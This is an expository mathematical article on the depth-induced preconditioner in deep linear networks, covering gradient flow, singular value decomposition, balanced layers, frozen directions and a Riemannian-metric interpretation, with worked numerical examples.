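# How Depth Preconditions Gradient Descent: Factorised Weights and the Singular Value Decomposition

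## Gradient descent, singular values and products of weight matrices

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the search for good values of those numbers. Sometimes a product of several matrices replaces the single matrix. The product is itself a matrix, so this adds nothing to what the layer can compute, but it changes how the layer trains. When gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each factor separately, the product follows a transformed version of the gradient that a single matrix would have followed. The *depth-induced preconditioner* is the map that transforms the gradient. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) derived it for any number of factors in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*. Their result relies on the gradient step, preconditioning and the singular value decomposition.

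### The gradient step

Training starts from a *loss*, a function $L$ that turns the weights into one number, larger when the model's outputs are worse. For a model with a single weight $w$ and a target value of 1, the squared loss is $L(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. The *gradient* $\nabla L$ collects the derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight. A small change $d$ in the weights alters the loss by about $\nabla L(w)^\top d$, and among all changes of a given length, the one that lowers the loss most points exactly opposite to the gradient. Gradient descent therefore repeats the step

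$$w \;\leftarrow\; w-\eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where the positive number $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. The linear estimate holds only close by, which puts a ceiling on $\eta$. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$, any learning rate below $2/\lambda_{\max}$ lowers the loss at every step until the gradient reaches zero; the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) has the proof.

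With two weights, the upper limit on the step size $\eta$ can slow convergence. The loss $L(x,y)=\tfrac12(x^2+9y^2)$ has its minimum at the origin and the gradient $(x,\,9y)$, so one step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta$ and $y$ by $1-9\eta$. If $\eta$ is tiny, $x$ shrinks slowly, and if $\eta$ is above $2/9$, $y$ grows in magnitude. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) works out the best compromise for curvatures of 1 and 9 as $\eta=0.2$, which multiplies $x$ by $0.8$ and $y$ by $-0.8$ at each step. From $(9,1)$ the weights go to $(7.2,-0.8)$ and then to $(5.76,\,0.64)$, with $y$ changing sign each time, and they need 21 steps to come a hundred times closer to the minimum.

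If the learning rate shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion, the zigzag smooths out into a curve. The limit is *gradient flow*, the differential equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla L(w),$$

in which the time $t$ corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Gradient descent is the Euler discretisation of this equation, as *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) puts it: a chain of short straight segments that approximates the curve. In the valley the flow gives $x(t)=x(0)e^{-t}$ and $y(t)=y(0)e^{-9t}$. Most of the theory of matrix products concerns the flow, because the differential equation is easier to handle than the recursion. Many of the results carry over to finite steps, according to Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, either through a parallel argument for the discrete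 steps or through a bound on how far descent strays from flow.

### Preconditioning

The valley is slow because one learning rate has to serve two curvatures. A *preconditioner* is a matrix $P$ that multiplies the gradient before the step:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w-\eta\,P\,\nabla L(w).$$

Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $1$ and $1/9$. The transformed gradient is $(x,y)$. Its negative points straight at the minimum, so a single step with $\eta=1$ reaches it. Under gradient flow from $(9,1)$, the plain path is the curve $y=(x/9)^9$, which drops almost at once to the valley floor and then runs along it. The preconditioned path is the line $y=x/9$. Both flows converge to the origin because $P$ is invertible and $P\nabla L$ therefore vanishes only where $\nabla L$ does.

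For a quadratic loss, the ideal $P$ is the inverse of the matrix of curvatures. Computing it usually takes as much computation as solving the original problem, so practical methods use approximations that need less. A badly chosen preconditioner can slow convergence. If $P$ has diagonal entries $1$ and $9$ in the same valley, the effective curvatures become 1 and 81, the best attainable factor per step worsens from 0.8 to about 0.976, and the number of steps rises from 21 to 187. The depth-induced preconditioner depends on the current weights but does not depend on the curvature of the loss, so it may or may not suit a given problem.

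### Singular values and the components of a gradient

The weights in question form a matrix, and the coordinates in which the depth-induced preconditioner is simple come from the *singular value decomposition* (SVD). Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, builds it from a picture. A $2\times2$ matrix $W$ sends the unit circle to an ellipse. The axes of the ellipse are perpendicular, as they must be, and the input vectors that land on those axes turn out to be perpendicular as well, although $W$ distorts most right angles. Write $v_1,v_2$ for these unit inputs, $u_1,u_2$ for unit vectors along the axes, and $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge0$ for the half-lengths of the axes. Then $Wv_r=\sigma_r u_r$, which amounts to

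$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top .$$

The $\sigma_r$ are the singular values, and the $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the left and right singular vectors. Each $u_rv_r^\top$ is a column times a row, which makes it a *rank-one* matrix, and its outputs all lie along $u_r$. Larger matrices decompose the same way, with more terms.

One of Agron's small examples is easy to do by hand:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

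The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$, and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues. Multiplying $(1,1)$ by $W^\top W$ gives $(9,9)$; multiplying $(1,-1)$ gives $(1,-1)$ back. The eigenvalues are therefore 9 and 1, and the singular values 3 and 1. Scaled to length one, the right singular vectors are $v_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Applying $W$ to them gives $3\,(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, so $u_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Put together,

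$$W=3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left and right vectors nearly coincide here only because $W$ is symmetric. In general they are unrelated. For example, Agron finds $v_1$ at 58.28° and $u_1$ at 31.72° for the shear with rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. The matrix determines its singular values completely, but $u_r$ and $v_r$ can change sign together, and vectors with equal singular values can rotate among themselves.

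We can also pair left and right singular vectors with different indices, which gives four matrices $u_rv_{r'}^\top$ in total, with $r$ and $r'$ each equal to 1 or 2. If we treat each matrix as a list of four numbers, all four have length one and are perpendicular to one another. They form a basis, so every $2\times2$ matrix is a unique combination of them. The component of a matrix $G$ along $u_rv_{r'}^\top$ is $u_r^\top G\,v_{r'}$. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, this component is the rate at which the loss changes as $W$ moves in the direction $u_rv_{r'}^\top$.

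Suppose the gradient at the matrix above is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient $G$ has components 4 along $u_1v_1^\top$, $-2$ along $u_2v_2^\top$, $-2$ along $u_2v_1^\top$ and 0 along $u_1v_2^\top$. An ordinary gradient step subtracts $\eta G$. To first order, this lowers the large singular value by $4\eta$ and raises the small one by $2\eta$, while the component along $u_2v_1^\top$ rotates the singular vectors. Factorising $W$ keeps the same four directions but multiplies the component along each $u_rv_{r'}^\top$ by a factor that grows with $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r'}$.

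### Linear networks

A *linear network* of depth $N$ passes its input through $N$ matrices in turn and computes $W_N\cdots W_1x$. It lacks the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks apply between layers, so the whole network is one linear map, the *end-to-end matrix*

$$W=W_N\cdots W_1 .$$

Narrow hidden layers limit the rank of the product matrix $W$. For example, a hidden layer with a single unit forces $W$ to have rank at most one. Cohen and Razin therefore require every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. The network can then represent exactly the same linear maps as a single matrix of the same shape as $W$. A depth-3 network of $100\times100$ matrices uses 30,000 parameters to represent a matrix with 10,000 entries.

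That redundancy makes linear networks a poor choice for general machine learning but useful for experiments. If an ordinary network trains faster with more layers, the reason could be that the deeper network can represent a better fit. Arora and colleagues chose linear networks to rule this out. The loss of the deep network at $(W_1,\dots,W_N)$ is by definition the loss of the single-matrix model at $W_N\cdots W_1$, so the best achievable loss is the same at every depth, and any difference in training comes from optimisation alone. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) also starts by separating depth from expressiveness in this way.

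Factorising $W$ does change the shape of the loss. Even when $L$ is convex as a function of $W$, it is not convex as a function of the factors, apart from degenerate cases. Cohen and Razin prove this by noting that the gradient with respect to any one factor contains all the other factors, so it vanishes when every factor is zero. If the loss were convex in the factors, that point would be a global minimum, but the zero matrix is rarely the best fit. For squared loss, the survey by Wendin and Altafini (2025), *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, describes a landscape with infinitely many global minima and saddle points, where every local minimum is global.

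The motion of $W$ is generally hard to follow because matrix multiplication is not commutative and because the singular vectors rotate while the singular values change. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) identifies both difficulties. Neither arises with $1\times1$ matrices.

### Two numbers in place of one

Replace a single weight $w$ by a product $w=ab$, and write $g$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$. By the chain rule the derivative with respect to $a$ is $bg$, and with respect to $b$ it is $ag$. After one step of gradient descent on both numbers the product is

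$$(a-\eta bg)(b-\eta ag)=w-\eta\,(a^2+b^2)\,g+\eta^2g^2w .$$

For small $\eta$ the last term is negligible, so the product moves by about $-\eta(a^2+b^2)g$. This is an ordinary gradient step with the learning rate multiplied by $a^2+b^2$. The multiplier is 8 at $a=b=2$ but 0.02 at $a=b=0.1$, where the same slope moves the product 400 times less. At $a=b=0$ the product does not move at all, however steep the loss. Unlike the invertible $P$ for the valley, this preconditioner can therefore stop training at a point that is not a minimum.

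The path to a target of 1 shows the effect over time. With the squared loss and a starting point of $a=b=0.1$, which makes $w=0.01$, the product follows $dw/dt=2w(1-w)$ under gradient flow, whereas a plain weight follows $dw/dt=1-w$. The product barely moves at first and passes 0.5 at time 2.30, compared with 0.68 for the plain weight. It then catches up quickly, and both reach 0.99 at the same time, about 4.60, because of the particular start and end values chosen here.

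The value of $w$ alone does not settle the multiplier. With $a=4$ and $b=1$ the product is 4, as it is with $a=b=2$, but the multiplier is 17. Under gradient flow $a^2$ and $b^2$ both change at the rate $-2gw$, so their difference $a^2-b^2$ keeps its starting value for the whole of training. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) this one number, for positive starting weights and a positive target, determines which of the infinitely many pairs with the right product the flow reaches. It also fixes the multiplier at any given $w$:

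$$a^2+b^2=\sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2+4w^2}.$$

The multiplier is $2|w|$ when $a$ and $b$ start equal, but if they start far apart, it hardly depends on $w$ until $w$ has grown.

With finite steps, gradient descent conserves $a^2-b^2$ only approximately. Each step multiplies it by $1-\eta^2g^2$, which is almost exactly 1 at small learning rates. The shrinkage adds up when the learning rate is so large that the sharpest curvature of the loss is near the limit of $2/\eta$ and the weights keep oscillating. In the simulations of *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026), gradient descent in that regime changed $a^2-b^2$ by an amount comparable to its original size and made the two factors more balanced, while gradient flow preserved $a^2-b^2$ up to numerical error.

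A preference among directions appears as soon as one factor is a vector. Arora and colleagues open their analysis with this case: a weight vector $w$ becomes a vector $a$ times a scalar $b$. The same expansion, again without the $\eta^2$ term, gives

$$\Delta w\approx-\eta\left(b^2\,\nabla L+(a^\top\nabla L)\,a\right),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient with respect to $w$. The part of the gradient perpendicular to $w$ gets the multiplier $b^2$, and the part along $w$ gets $b^2+\lVert a\rVert^2$, twice as much when the two factors have equal length. Arora and colleagues interpret the extra term as a kind of momentum. If training starts near zero, $w$ is a weighted sum of past gradients, so an extra push along $w$ is a push along the route already taken.

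Their claim for matrices has the same form, with singular directions in place of the single direction $w$. When gradient descent trains the factors from a small, balanced start, equal gradient components move the product far along directions with large singular values and very little along directions with singular values near zero.

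## A product of N matrices: deriving the preconditioner

Suppose a linear network has layers $W_1,\dots,W_N$ and a loss $L$ that depends on them only through their product $W$. Let $G$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $W$. The derivation works for any differentiable $L$, because $L$ enters only through $G$.

### The gradient of each layer

Add a small matrix $\Delta$ to one layer $W_j$ and leave the others alone. The product changes by $W_N\cdots W_{j+1}\,\Delta\,W_{j-1}\cdots W_1$, and the loss changes by the sum of the entries of that matrix, each weighted by the matching entry of $G$. Collecting everything that multiplies $\Delta$ gives the gradient for the layer:

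$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j}=(W_N\cdots W_{j+1})^\top\,G\,(W_{j-1}\cdots W_1)^\top .$$

The empty product at the first and last layers counts as the identity matrix. For two scalar layers, the formula reduces to the chain rule and gives the derivatives $bg$ and $ag$.

Gradient flow moves each layer at the rate $-\partial L/\partial W_j$. To find how the product moves, abbreviate the layers above $W_j$ as $A_j=W_N\cdots W_{j+1}$ and the layers below it as $B_j=W_{j-1}\cdots W_1$. The product rule for derivatives then gives

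$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\sum_{j=1}^N A_j\,\frac{dW_j}{dt}\,B_j=-\sum_{j=1}^N A_jA_j^\top\,G\,B_j^\top B_j .$$

This equation holds for any starting weights, and it shows that $W$ changes by a linear transformation of $G$. But the transformation depends on the individual layers, and infinitely many sets of layers have the same product. To predict how $W$ moves from $W$ alone, we need a further relation between neighbouring layers.

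### The conserved imbalance

The layer gradients supply that relation. Multiply the gradient of $W_{j+1}$ by $W_{j+1}^\top$ from the left, and the gradient of $W_j$ by $W_j^\top$ from the right. Both results equal $(W_N\cdots W_{j+1})^\top G\,(W_j\cdots W_1)^\top$, so under gradient flow

$$W_{j+1}^\top\frac{dW_{j+1}}{dt}=\frac{dW_j}{dt}W_j^\top .$$

Now add to each side its own transpose. The left side becomes the time derivative of $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}$ and the right side becomes the time derivative of $W_jW_j^\top$. The two matrices change at the same rate, and their difference, the *imbalance*

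$$D_j=W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}-W_jW_j^\top ,$$

keeps its starting value for the whole of training. For two scalars this is the conservation of $a^2-b^2$.

The law comes from a symmetry of the product. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_j$ by $MW_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ by $W_{j+1}M^{-1}$ leaves $W$ unchanged. These replacements therefore do not change the loss, so its gradient is perpendicular to them. For $M$ close to the identity, this condition means exactly that the two multiplied gradients are equal.

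Menon (2024), in *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network*, calls the same fact "thin gradients" and describes it by counting dimensions. Three $100\times100$ layers contain 30,000 weights, but at any point the possible gradients span at most 10,000 dimensions, one for each entry of $W$. The two imbalance matrices are symmetric, so together they fix another 10,100 dimensions. If the layers are balanced and $W$ has full rank, the remaining 9,900 dimensions are rotations inserted between neighbouring layers, which change neither the product nor the imbalance.

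### Balanced layers

Layers are *balanced* when every imbalance is zero, that is, when

$$W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}=W_jW_j^\top\qquad\text{for } j=1,\dots,N-1 .$$

By the conservation law, layers that start balanced stay balanced. Arora and colleagues assume such a start.

Balance makes the singular vectors of neighbouring layers match. The argument is shortest for square matrices, the case that Cohen and Razin write out. The eigenvectors of $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}$ are the right singular vectors of $W_{j+1}$, and those of $W_jW_j^\top$ are the left singular vectors of $W_j$, in both cases with squared singular values as eigenvalues. If the two matrices are equal, the layers share their singular values, and the directions in which $W_j$ delivers its output are the directions that $W_{j+1}$ stretches. We can therefore choose rotations $Q_0,\dots,Q_N$ and one diagonal matrix $S$ such that

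$$W_j=Q_j\,S\,Q_{j-1}^\top\quad\text{for every } j,\qquad\text{and}\qquad W=Q_N\,S^N\,Q_0^\top .$$

In the product, each inner $Q_j^\top Q_j$ is the identity and drops out. The last expression is a singular value decomposition of $W$, with the $u_r$ as the columns of $Q_N$ and the $v_r$ as the columns of $Q_0$. Every layer therefore has the singular values $\sigma_r^{1/N}$. For example, if $W$ has singular values 8 and 1 and the depth is 3, each layer has singular values 2 and 1.

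Assuming balance does not restrict what the network can represent, because any matrix $U\Sigma V^\top$ has the balanced factors $U\Sigma^{1/N}$, $N-2$ copies of $\Sigma^{1/N}$, and $\Sigma^{1/N}V^\top$. Layers that all start as the identity matrix are also balanced. Lindsey and Menon (2025) proved in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network* that among all factorisations of a full-rank $W$, the balanced ones are exactly those with the smallest sum of squared weights. For example, the scalar 4 has the balanced factorisation $2\cdot2$, with sum 8, and the unbalanced factorisation $4\cdot1$, with sum 17.

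Independent random layers are not balanced, but their imbalance is small when their weights are small, because it is quadratic in the weights. If the layers start with singular values of about 0.1, the imbalance is about 0.01 and stays that size. When one of a layer's singular values reaches 2, the corresponding eigenvalue of $W_jW_j^\top$ is 4, and the imbalance is only 0.25% of that. At the start, though, the imbalance is as large as the two matrices whose difference defines it. The balanced theory is therefore an approximation that improves as the weights grow from a small random start, and it can be badly wrong for layers that start far out of balance.

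### The end-to-end flow

With balanced layers, the matrices $A_j$ and $B_j$ simplify. The layers above $W_j$ multiply to $A_j=Q_NS^{N-j}Q_j^\top$, which gives

$$A_jA_j^\top=Q_N\,S^{2(N-j)}\,Q_N^\top=(WW^\top)^{\frac{N-j}{N}},$$

because $WW^\top=Q_NS^{2N}Q_N^\top$. A fractional power of a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues keeps the eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. In the same way $B_j^\top B_j=(W^\top W)^{(j-1)/N}$. Substituting both into the equation for $dW/dt$ and adding up the terms in the opposite order gives the result of Arora and colleagues:

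$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^N (WW^\top)^{\frac{j-1}{N}}\,G\,(W^\top W)^{\frac{N-j}{N}} .$$

The separate layers no longer appear in this equation. At depth 1, the right side is $-G$, which is ordinary gradient flow. At depth 2, it is $-G\,(W^\top W)^{1/2}-(WW^\top)^{1/2}\,G$. For $1\times1$ matrices, the sum multiplies the gradient by $N|w|^{2-2/N}$. At depth 2 this is $2|w|$, the multiplier for two equal scalar factors.

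Training often includes *weight decay*, which also shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. Each layer then moves at the rate $-\lambda W_j-\partial L/\partial W_j$, where $\lambda\ge0$ sets the strength. In the product rule, each of the $N$ layers contributes its own $-\lambda W$, so the product decays $N$ times as fast as a single matrix would:

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-N\lambda W-\sum_{j=1}^N (WW^\top)^{\frac{j-1}{N}}\,G\,(W^\top W)^{\frac{N-j}{N}} .$$

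The equation still requires a balanced start, and weight decay preserves balance. With decay, the imbalance satisfies $dD_j/dt=-2\lambda D_j$, so an imbalance of zero stays zero and any other shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Lindsey and Menon found the same exponential for gradient flow on half the sum of squared weights, restricted to the factorisations of one full-rank $W$, where the imbalance shrinks as $e^{-2t}$.

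### Eigendirections and eigenvalues

To put the transformation into the form of a preconditioner, stack the columns of a matrix $X$ into one long vector, $\mathrm{vec}(X)$. The *Kronecker product* $B\otimes A$ is the large matrix made of blocks, one for each entry of $B$, in which the block for entry $b_{ik}$ is $b_{ik}A$. It turns multiplication from both sides into a single multiplication, $\mathrm{vec}(AXB)=(B^\top\otimes A)\,\mathrm{vec}(X)$. Without weight decay, and with $k=N-j$ numbering the terms, the flow becomes

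$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{vec}(W)}{dt}=-P_W\,\mathrm{vec}(G),\qquad P_W=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\bigl(W^\top W\bigr)^{k/N}\otimes\bigl(WW^\top\bigr)^{(N-1-k)/N} .$$

This $P_W$ is the depth-induced preconditioner. For a $100\times100$ matrix $W$ it has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, but the singular value decomposition of $W$ makes it diagonal. Put the rank-one matrix $u_rv_{r'}^\top$ in the place of $G$. Since $u_r$ is an eigenvector of $WW^\top$ and $v_{r'}$ is an eigenvector of $W^\top W$, each term of the sum returns the same rank-one matrix times a number. The matrices $u_rv_{r'}^\top$ are therefore the eigendirections of the preconditioner, and their eigenvalues are

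$$p_{rr'}=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\bigl(\sigma_r^{2/N}\bigr)^{N-1-k}\bigl(\sigma_{r'}^{2/N}\bigr)^{k} .$$

The sum is a geometric series. With $a=\sigma_r^{2/N}$ and $b=\sigma_{r'}^{2/N}$ it reads $a^{N-1}+a^{N-2}b+\dots+b^{N-1}$, which equals $(a^N-b^N)/(a-b)$ when $a$ and $b$ differ. That gives the closed form used by Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*:

$$p_{rr'}=\frac{\sigma_r^2-\sigma_{r'}^2}{\sigma_r^{2/N}-\sigma_{r'}^{2/N}}\quad\text{if }\sigma_r\neq\sigma_{r'},\qquad p_{rr}=N\sigma_r^{2-2/N} .$$

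No eigenvalue is negative, so the loss cannot rise under the flow. At depth 2 and above, $p_{rr'}$ grows with both $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r'}$. The diagonal eigenvalue $p_{rr}$ sets how fast the singular value $\sigma_r$ changes, and the mixed eigenvalues make rotations between two large modes faster than rotations between two small ones.

For two modes, the ratio of the diagonal eigenvalues is $(\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^{2-2/N}$. Multiplying $W$ by a constant scales all the eigenvalues by the same factor, which a change in the learning rate can cancel. This scaling does not change the ratio, so the ratio measures the part of the effect that changing the learning rate cannot reproduce.

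### An example with singular values 8 and 1

Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 8 and 1. Its singular vectors are the coordinate axes, so the component of $G$ along $u_rv_{r'}^\top$ is the entry of $G$ in row $r$ and column $r'$. At depth 3, $8^{2/3}=4$ and $1^{2/3}=1$, so the preconditioner's eigenvalues are $3\cdot4^2=48$ for the first diagonal entry of $G$, $4^2+4+1=21$ for both off-diagonal entries, and $3$ for the second diagonal entry.

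| Depth $N$ | $u_1v_1^\top$ | $u_1v_2^\top$ and $u_2v_1^\top$ | $u_2v_2^\top$ | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 48 | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| 6 | 192 | 63 | 6 | 32 |

The ratio in the last column is $8^{2-2/N}$. As $N$ grows, it rises towards 64, the square of the ratio of the singular values. The second and third layers raise it from 1 to 16, which is two thirds of the total increase on a log scale.

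Suppose the gradient at this $W$ is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest entry, 4, belongs to the small mode. Multiplying each entry by its eigenvalue gives the transformed gradients

$$\begin{pmatrix}16&18\\-9&8\end{pmatrix}\ \text{at depth 2},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}48&42\\-21&12\end{pmatrix}\ \text{at depth 3}.$$

At depth 3, the large mode moves four times as fast as the small one, although its slope is only a quarter as steep.

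The layers themselves give the same answer. At depth 3, let all three be diagonal with entries 2 and 1. These are balanced and multiply to $W$. The formula for the layer gradients gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&8\\-1&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\-2&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_3}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\-4&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

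One step of ordinary gradient descent on the three layers, with a learning rate of 0.001, produces a new product, which we can compare with $W$ minus 0.001 times the transformed gradient:

$$\begin{pmatrix}7.9521&-0.0418\\0.0209&0.9880\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(actual)},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}7.952&-0.042\\0.021&0.988\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(predicted)}.$$

Large eigenvalues alone do not make training faster. Suppose this $W$ is close to a minimum where the loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. With a single matrix, gradient descent is stable for learning rates up to 2, but at depth 3 the effective curvature along $u_1v_1^\top$ is 48, and the limit drops to $2/48$. If the learning rate is divided by 48, the large mode converges as fast as it would without factorisation, and the small mode converges 16 times more slowly. Depth helps only when the loss is flat along directions with large singular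 values or steep along directions with small ones.

The example also shows how the effect of weight decay changes with depth, since the preconditioner acts on the gradient but not on the decay term. A singular value $\sigma_r$ stops changing when the two cancel, which requires a slope of size $\lambda\sigma_r^{2/N-1}$ along $u_rv_r^\top$. For a single matrix, the required slope is $8\lambda$ for a singular value of 8 and $\lambda$ for a singular value of 1. At depth 2, it is $\lambda$ for both. At depth 3, it is only $\lambda/2$ for the singular value of 8 and still $\lambda$ for the singular value of 1. With three or more layers, weight decay therefore suppresses small modes the most, which adds to the bias toward modes that are already large.

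### Frozen directions, rank and width

If one of two singular values is zero, only one term of the sum is nonzero, and $p_{rr'}$ equals the other singular value raised to the power $2-2/N$. If both are zero, $p_{rr'}$ is zero at any depth above 1. If the singular value 1 in the example is changed to 0, the depth-3 eigenvalues become 48, 16, 16 and 0. The gradient can still change the large singular value and rotate its singular vectors, but it cannot move $W$ along $u_2v_2^\top$, however steep the loss is in that direction.

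Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks*, identified the frozen directions for a matrix of any rank $k$. The available directions are exactly those that keep the rank at $k$ to first order. For a $100\times100$ matrix of rank 5, 975 of the 10,000 dimensions are available.

This does not quite prove that the rank stays at $k$. Fractional powers are not smooth at zero, so the end-to-end equation might have several solutions from the same starting point, and the rank might increase along one of them. Bah and colleagues ruled this out for squared loss with full-rank input data. They replaced one hidden layer with a narrower one of width $k$ and chose new balanced weights with the same product. The product $W$, together with $(W^\top W)^{1/N}$ and $(WW^\top)^{1/N}$, satisfies a smooth system of equations that has only one solution from a given start. The products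 of the narrow and wide networks therefore follow the same path, and their rank never exceeds $k$ because the narrow network has a layer of width $k$.

They also showed that the rank cannot fall in finite time, although it can fall in the limit as a singular value shrinks towards zero. This result depends on the layers being balanced. If two scalar layers with a target of 1 start at $a=0$ and $b=1$, their product is initially zero, but $a$ grows at once and the product grows with it. From the balanced start $a=b=0$, the product stays at zero.

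Training stops short of a minimum wherever the only nonzero components of $G$ are frozen, as with two scalars at zero. Bah and colleagues proved that from almost every start, the flow reaches the best fit among matrices of some rank $k$. For depth 2, they also proved that it almost always reaches the best fit the network can represent.

Random starting weights almost never give a singular value of exactly zero, so in practice small modes are slow instead of frozen. With a singular value of 0.001, the diagonal eigenvalue is 0.002 at depth 2 and 0.0003 at depth 3, so the mode can at first grow at only these fractions of the speed of a single matrix with the same slope.

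The widths of the hidden layers do not appear in the end-to-end equation. Two depth-3 networks for a $100\times100$ matrix, one with hidden layers of width 100 and one with width 1,000, follow the same path if they start balanced with the same product. A hidden width below 100 limits the rank of $W$, but a starting matrix within that limit follows the same path as in a wider network. Arora and colleagues conclude that we can get the effect of depth on optimisation with little extra computation, since very narrow extra layers can be enough. Width can still matter indirectly if we draw the layers at random, because it affects the size of the initial product and how far the layers are from balance.

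### Position and past movement

Arora and colleagues point out that this preconditioner looks odd as algorithm design. There is usually no reason for an optimiser's steps to depend on the absolute position of the weights. If we shifted the loss and the starting point by the same amount, plain gradient descent would take exactly the same steps. With the depth-induced preconditioner, the steps would change, because it depends on the singular values of $W$, which depend on how far $W$ is from the zero matrix.

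Their explanation is the same as for a vector times a scalar. When training starts near zero, $W$ is in effect the sum of all past steps, so a large singular value marks a direction in which training has already moved a long way. The preconditioner speeds up further movement along that direction. This resembles momentum, a method that adds a share of earlier steps to each new one, but momentum stores past steps separately and gradually reduces their influence. A matrix product stores them in the weights, where a step's effect lasts until later steps undo it.

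With other starting points, the size of a singular value does not indicate how far it has moved. If all layers start as the identity, $W$ does too, so every singular value is 1 and every eigenvalue of the preconditioner is $N$. The preconditioner therefore scales all directions equally at first. Suppose one singular value then rises to 8 and another falls to 0.1. Both have moved from their starting value, but at depth 2 their diagonal eigenvalues are 16 and 0.2, so the factorisation accelerates the first mode and slows the second.

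### Steepest descent under another metric

Arora and colleagues proved that, for networks with a single output and a depth above 2, the transformed gradient is not the gradient of any function of $W$, provided that the original gradient is continuous near $W=0$ and does not vanish there. So no penalty term added to the loss could reproduce the effect of depth.

Bah and colleagues showed that the flow is nevertheless a form of steepest descent. The steepest direction is the one that lowers the loss most among all small moves of a given length, so it depends on how we measure length. A *Riemannian metric* is a rule for measuring the length of small moves that may vary from point to point. Bah and colleagues measure a small move $Z$ at the matrix $W$ with the inverse of the preconditioner:

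$$\lVert Z\rVert_W^2=\mathrm{vec}(Z)^\top P_W^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(Z)=\sum_{r,r'}\frac{z_{rr'}^2}{p_{rr'}},$$

where $z_{rr'}$ is the component of $Z$ along $u_rv_{r'}^\top$. Among moves of equal length under this rule, the one that lowers the loss most is proportional to $-P_W\,\mathrm{vec}(G)$, which is the direction of the end-to-end flow. When $W$ has rank $k$ below the maximum, the preconditioner has no inverse on the frozen directions, and the metric applies only to moves within the set of rank-$k$ matrices.

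In the depth-3 example, a move of size $\delta$ along $u_1v_1^\top$ has squared length $\delta^2/48$, and the same move along $u_2v_2^\top$ has squared length $\delta^2/3$, so the first move is a quarter as long. Raising the singular value 8 by $\delta$ means raising the entry 2 in each of the three layers by some $\varepsilon$. The product rises by $3\cdot2^2\varepsilon=12\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon=\delta/12$, and the squared changes to the weights add up to $3\varepsilon^2=\delta^2/48$. Raising the singular value 1 by $\delta$ takes $\varepsilon=\delta/3$ in each layer, for a total of $\delta^2/3$. Large singular values need smaller weight changes because the other layers amplify the change in each layer.

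Menon and Yu proved that when $W$ has full rank, the length of a move of $W$ in any direction is the Euclidean length of the smallest balanced change to the layers that produces it. This makes the map from balanced layers to their product a *Riemannian submersion*. The metric that Bah and colleagues found by inverting the preconditioner is therefore the Euclidean metric on the layers, carried over to the product. We can check this for the gradient above by computing the rate at which the loss falls in two ways. The squared entries of the three layer gradients add up to $97+52+52=201$, and the preconditioner also gives $48\cdot1+21\cdot4+21\cdot1+3\cdot16=201$.

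Menon's account extends this picture, calling the layers "upstairs" and their product "downstairs". Many balanced sets of layers have the same product $W$, and Menon and Yu computed the volume of the space they form. For a full-rank $W$ with distinct singular values, the volume is a constant times the product of $\sqrt{p_{rr'}}$ over all pairs $r<r'$. In the depth-3 example, this is a constant times $\sqrt{21}$. Menon treats the logarithm of the volume as an entropy, by analogy with the number of microscopic states of a gas that share the same temperature and pressure. Menon also conjectures, though this remains unproved, that small random errors in training help select one solution when many fit the data equally well.

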